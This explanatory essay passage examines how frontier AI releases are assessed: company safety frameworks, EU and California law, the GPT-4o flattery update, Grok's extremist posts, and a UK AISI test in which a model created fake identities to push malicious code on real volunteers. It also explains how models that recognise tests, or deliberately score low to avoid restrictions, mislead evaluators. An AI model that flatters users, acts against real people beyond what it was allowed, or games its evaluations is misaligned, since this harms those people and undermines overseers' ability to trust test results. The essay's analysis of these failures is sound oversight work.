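Outside review is often optional. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the company has cut so much from the public report that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also request one.

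| Step | Around a release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | All three companies test new models | Google DeepMind checks throughout a model's life; OpenAI tests again after major changes |
| Safeguards | Required if the model reaches certain thresholds | Anthropic reports noteworthy changes in its next Risk Report |
| Written report | A report on the new model | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months |
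| Decision | Senior managers approve the release | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report |
| Outside review | Usually optional | Anthropic commissions a roughly yearly check of whether it followed its procedures |

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the clearest example of a recurring review. In them, Anthropic must describe any changes to its safeguards and reconsider some earlier decisions to use models inside the company in light of new information. Few ordinary checklists require a team to check whether its earlier answers were right. The yearly procedural check is less useful for predicting harm. It covers whether Anthropic followed its own rules but not whether the results were good, so a company could do well on it through symbolic compliance.

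The standard for a pass has also changed over time, so sign-offs from different years reflect different tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The current policy lists what the whole industry should do, but Anthropic no longer promises to do all of it alone, because less careful competitors could take the lead if it did. OpenAI once said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reports that it changed this rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new version for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

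### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

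| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before or at release | Assess and reduce severe risks, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, including a summary of its risk assessment |
| Regular updates | Update the report at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Review the framework every year, and normally send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
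| After a change | Update the report if its conclusions may no longer hold | Publish a new report for a substantially modified model |
| After an incident | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Neither law requires a regulator's permission before a release, so the developer still decides whether to release. But both require repeated reports, which would make it harder to treat one assessment as permanent clearance. The laws also create incident records that researchers could eventually compare with the original assessments, if regulators allowed access.

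Those records will leave out many harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad advice given by a chatbot to thousands of people would probably not count.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised and agreed with almost anything. In the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

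The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It generally did well in tests with prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before but had no launch test for it. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

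The trial with users was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and people often like being agreed with. Asking more users whether they liked the result could easily repeat the same mistake, because their answers would also depend on what pleased them at the time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to give more weight to testers who talk to the model. It also said that problems with personality, honesty or reliability could now block a release even if the measurements looked good. This is a sensible change, though one case doesn't show how often testers' doubts are right. OpenAI would have to publish how many other updates worried its testers but turned out fine.

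OpenAI's safety framework would not have stopped this update even if everyone had followed it, because flattery is not among the dangers it tracks. The harm also depended on how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that many more people were asking it for personal advice than a year earlier, so a flaw in its character could do more damage.

### A harmful change after release

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI apologised and explained that the underlying model had not changed. For 16 hours, outdated code had given Grok instructions that made it too easily influenced by the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

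Testing the model before its original release could not have revealed the effect of instructions that xAI added later. A quarterly review would have come too late to prevent the posts. xAI would have needed to test the new instructions before using them, or notice the first offensive replies and switch the instructions off.

xAI had already had a problem with Grok's instructions in May 2025, when an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised stricter checks on such changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, those measures either did not cover the new change or failed to stop it.

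### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were testing several frontier models on a cybersecurity exercise when they noticed data leaving a test system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute then checked 122 runs of the exercise and found 10 in which a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

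Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. In one, the model created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a real software project. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also complained to a volunteer about an unfair warning. Nobody accepted the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

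The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it accepted that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. The test is therefore good evidence of what the model would do without those protections, but little evidence of how often customers would see similar behaviour. The rate of nine in 43 also comes from one exercise, and a less tempting task could produce a much lower rate.

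Anthropic published its main written assessment from the time, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August, ten days after the institute first disclosed the incident. In it, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from Mythos 5's known faults is low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low". AI/TLDR (2026) describes the change as an adjustment for uncertainty, partly in response to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

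The incident is consistent with the rating, because the rating is for catastrophes and the test led to no known harm. But a reader who saw only the word "low" would hardly expect the model to invent people and use them against a stranger. Ratings for catastrophic risk are a poor guide to smaller harms, which customers are most likely to encounter.

In October, the institute published a second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about replaying the situation. When researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful, so an ethics questionnaire given to the model would have predicted its behavior poorly.

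### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the situation is too neat or resembles published tests. If it then behaves better, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

Let *p* be the share of situations in which a model misbehaves when it takes them to be real, *q* the share when it recognises a test, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. The test will then measure a misbehaviour rate of

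*r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

The table shows three invented models that never misbehave when they recognise a test, so *q* is zero.

| | Misbehaves when the situation seems real | Recognises tests | Rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Safer model | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Model that is better at recognising tests | 10% | 90% | 1% |

The second and third models get the same result, although the third is as dangerous as the original. A developer who looks only at the falling rate could easily conclude that the third model is safer than the original.

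The UK institute found something similar in its replays. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but their output also identified the situation as a test more often. The newer models may be safer, but they may also behave better mainly because the situation looks like a test. The results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In a hacking exercise, it may attack freely because it treats the target as imaginary. This seems an unlikely explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, since telling it that the target was real made no difference, though it may have treated that statement as false.

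Models have been able to recognise tests to some extent for a while. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell 1,000 test questions and ordinary conversations apart. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. Anthropic's current policy warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and its August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

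METR, an outside reviewer, shares this concern. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken Anthropic's conclusions about its behaviour.

Developers can make tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, or monitor what it does in real use. Monitoring is the most direct option because users' situations are real. Unlike the other two, it can't begin until people are using the model, so it can't support the original sign-off.

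Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability. A model that completes a difficult hacking task can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model might deliberately do badly if it realises that a high score would lead to restrictions, so low scores are less reliable evidence than high ones.

### When outsiders disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic's August report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's main products, but that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic uses that doubling as the test for its research threshold.

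METR had unusually good access when it checked this claim. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and that they held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

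METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

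Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them. Canada's impact scores have the same problem near a cut-off. Anthropic also decides itself whether it has crossed a threshold that can make outside review compulsory. In its favour, it invited METR in before declaring that it had crossed the threshold.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research |
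| Early November | In documents for its share sale, Anthropic says it may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR says the July models may already have crossed it |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

The early November statement comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic based its change of position on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It therefore adopted METR's position without accepting that its August report had been wrong.

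METR had corrected Anthropic before, over the February report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can evidently find weak arguments that a company's own reviewers have accepted or missed.

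But the public still has to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them against the full evidence.

Earlier reviewers had less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. It has since promised access similar to an employee's, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

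Funding is another problem. METR took no payment for its assessment, but Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer shared or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science behind the tests.

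### Better measurements, but few cases

Frontier sign-offs should tell a manager more than an ordinary ethics form because they include measurements that other researchers can check and find wrong. METR could recalculate Anthropic's speed-up, and the UK institute could replay an attack with one detail changed. A team's statement that it has considered security contains nothing to recalculate and is much harder to prove wrong.

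Tests can still miss rare failures. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a million similar uses a week, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures weekly. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

Tests also become less useful once models can complete nearly every task in them, because the results no longer show how much more capable the newest model is. ai.rud.is reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of research ability by August. Anthropic (2026) had already admitted in February, in its log of changes to the policy, that dangerous research abilities were becoming harder to rule out and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like.

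A safeguard can also fail without any change in the report on it. The August report disclosed a gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Like the border officers in the ArriveCAN case, people had relied on a protection that was not working as they believed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them, partly because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have kept private. A recurring report at least gives a company regular occasions to admit such problems.

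These cases don't show how often the forecasts were correct. GPT-4o, Grok and Mythos 5 are well known because something went wrong. Even a study that included the uneventful releases might cover too few frontier models to produce a reliable result, especially since developers keep changing the models and the tests.

Developers also add safeguards to models that fail a test, or keep them in-house, so researchers can't tell how many of those models would otherwise have caused harm. Outsiders occasionally learn about an unreleased model. AI/TLDR mentions one that is more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release, but a company can keep a model in-house for reasons other than a failed safety check.

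A clearer example came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). No particular incident prompted the pause, and outcomes alone will not show whether it was necessary.

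### Which lessons carry over from ordinary checklists

Sign-off tests for frontier AI models have nearly the same problem as ethics checklists, which is that they can leave out important questions. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for flattery. Developers need people who can look for faults outside the prepared list and delay a release before they can quantify their concern.

Frontier AI also needs new reviews after changes, including changes other than a new model. Grok's trouble came from its instructions, and Mythos 5 behaved as it did with its usual filters off and with access to the internet. A sign-off should therefore state which instructions, tools and filters it covers, so staff can tell when it no longer applies.

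Developers test frontier models extensively, so thoughtless box-ticking is less likely than on an ordinary form. The greater danger is that managers interpret a borderline result in the way that suits the business, even after experts have done careful work. Outside reviewers can help with this if they see the original data, as METR did.

The statistical methods work poorly for frontier models. There are too few models for a large randomised trial, and waiting for enough catastrophes to measure a test's accuracy would be unacceptable. Developers have to rely more on indirect evidence, such as training a model to have a hidden fault and checking whether the testers find it.

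The older checks dealt with nothing closely equivalent to a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during inspections, but engineers had programmed them to, whereas a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

The value of later monitoring also depends on how the developer releases the model. OpenAI and xAI ran their models on their own computers, so they could reverse a bad change within days. A developer that lets people download a model cannot take back the copies, even if monitoring later reveals a danger, so the check before release has to be much stricter.
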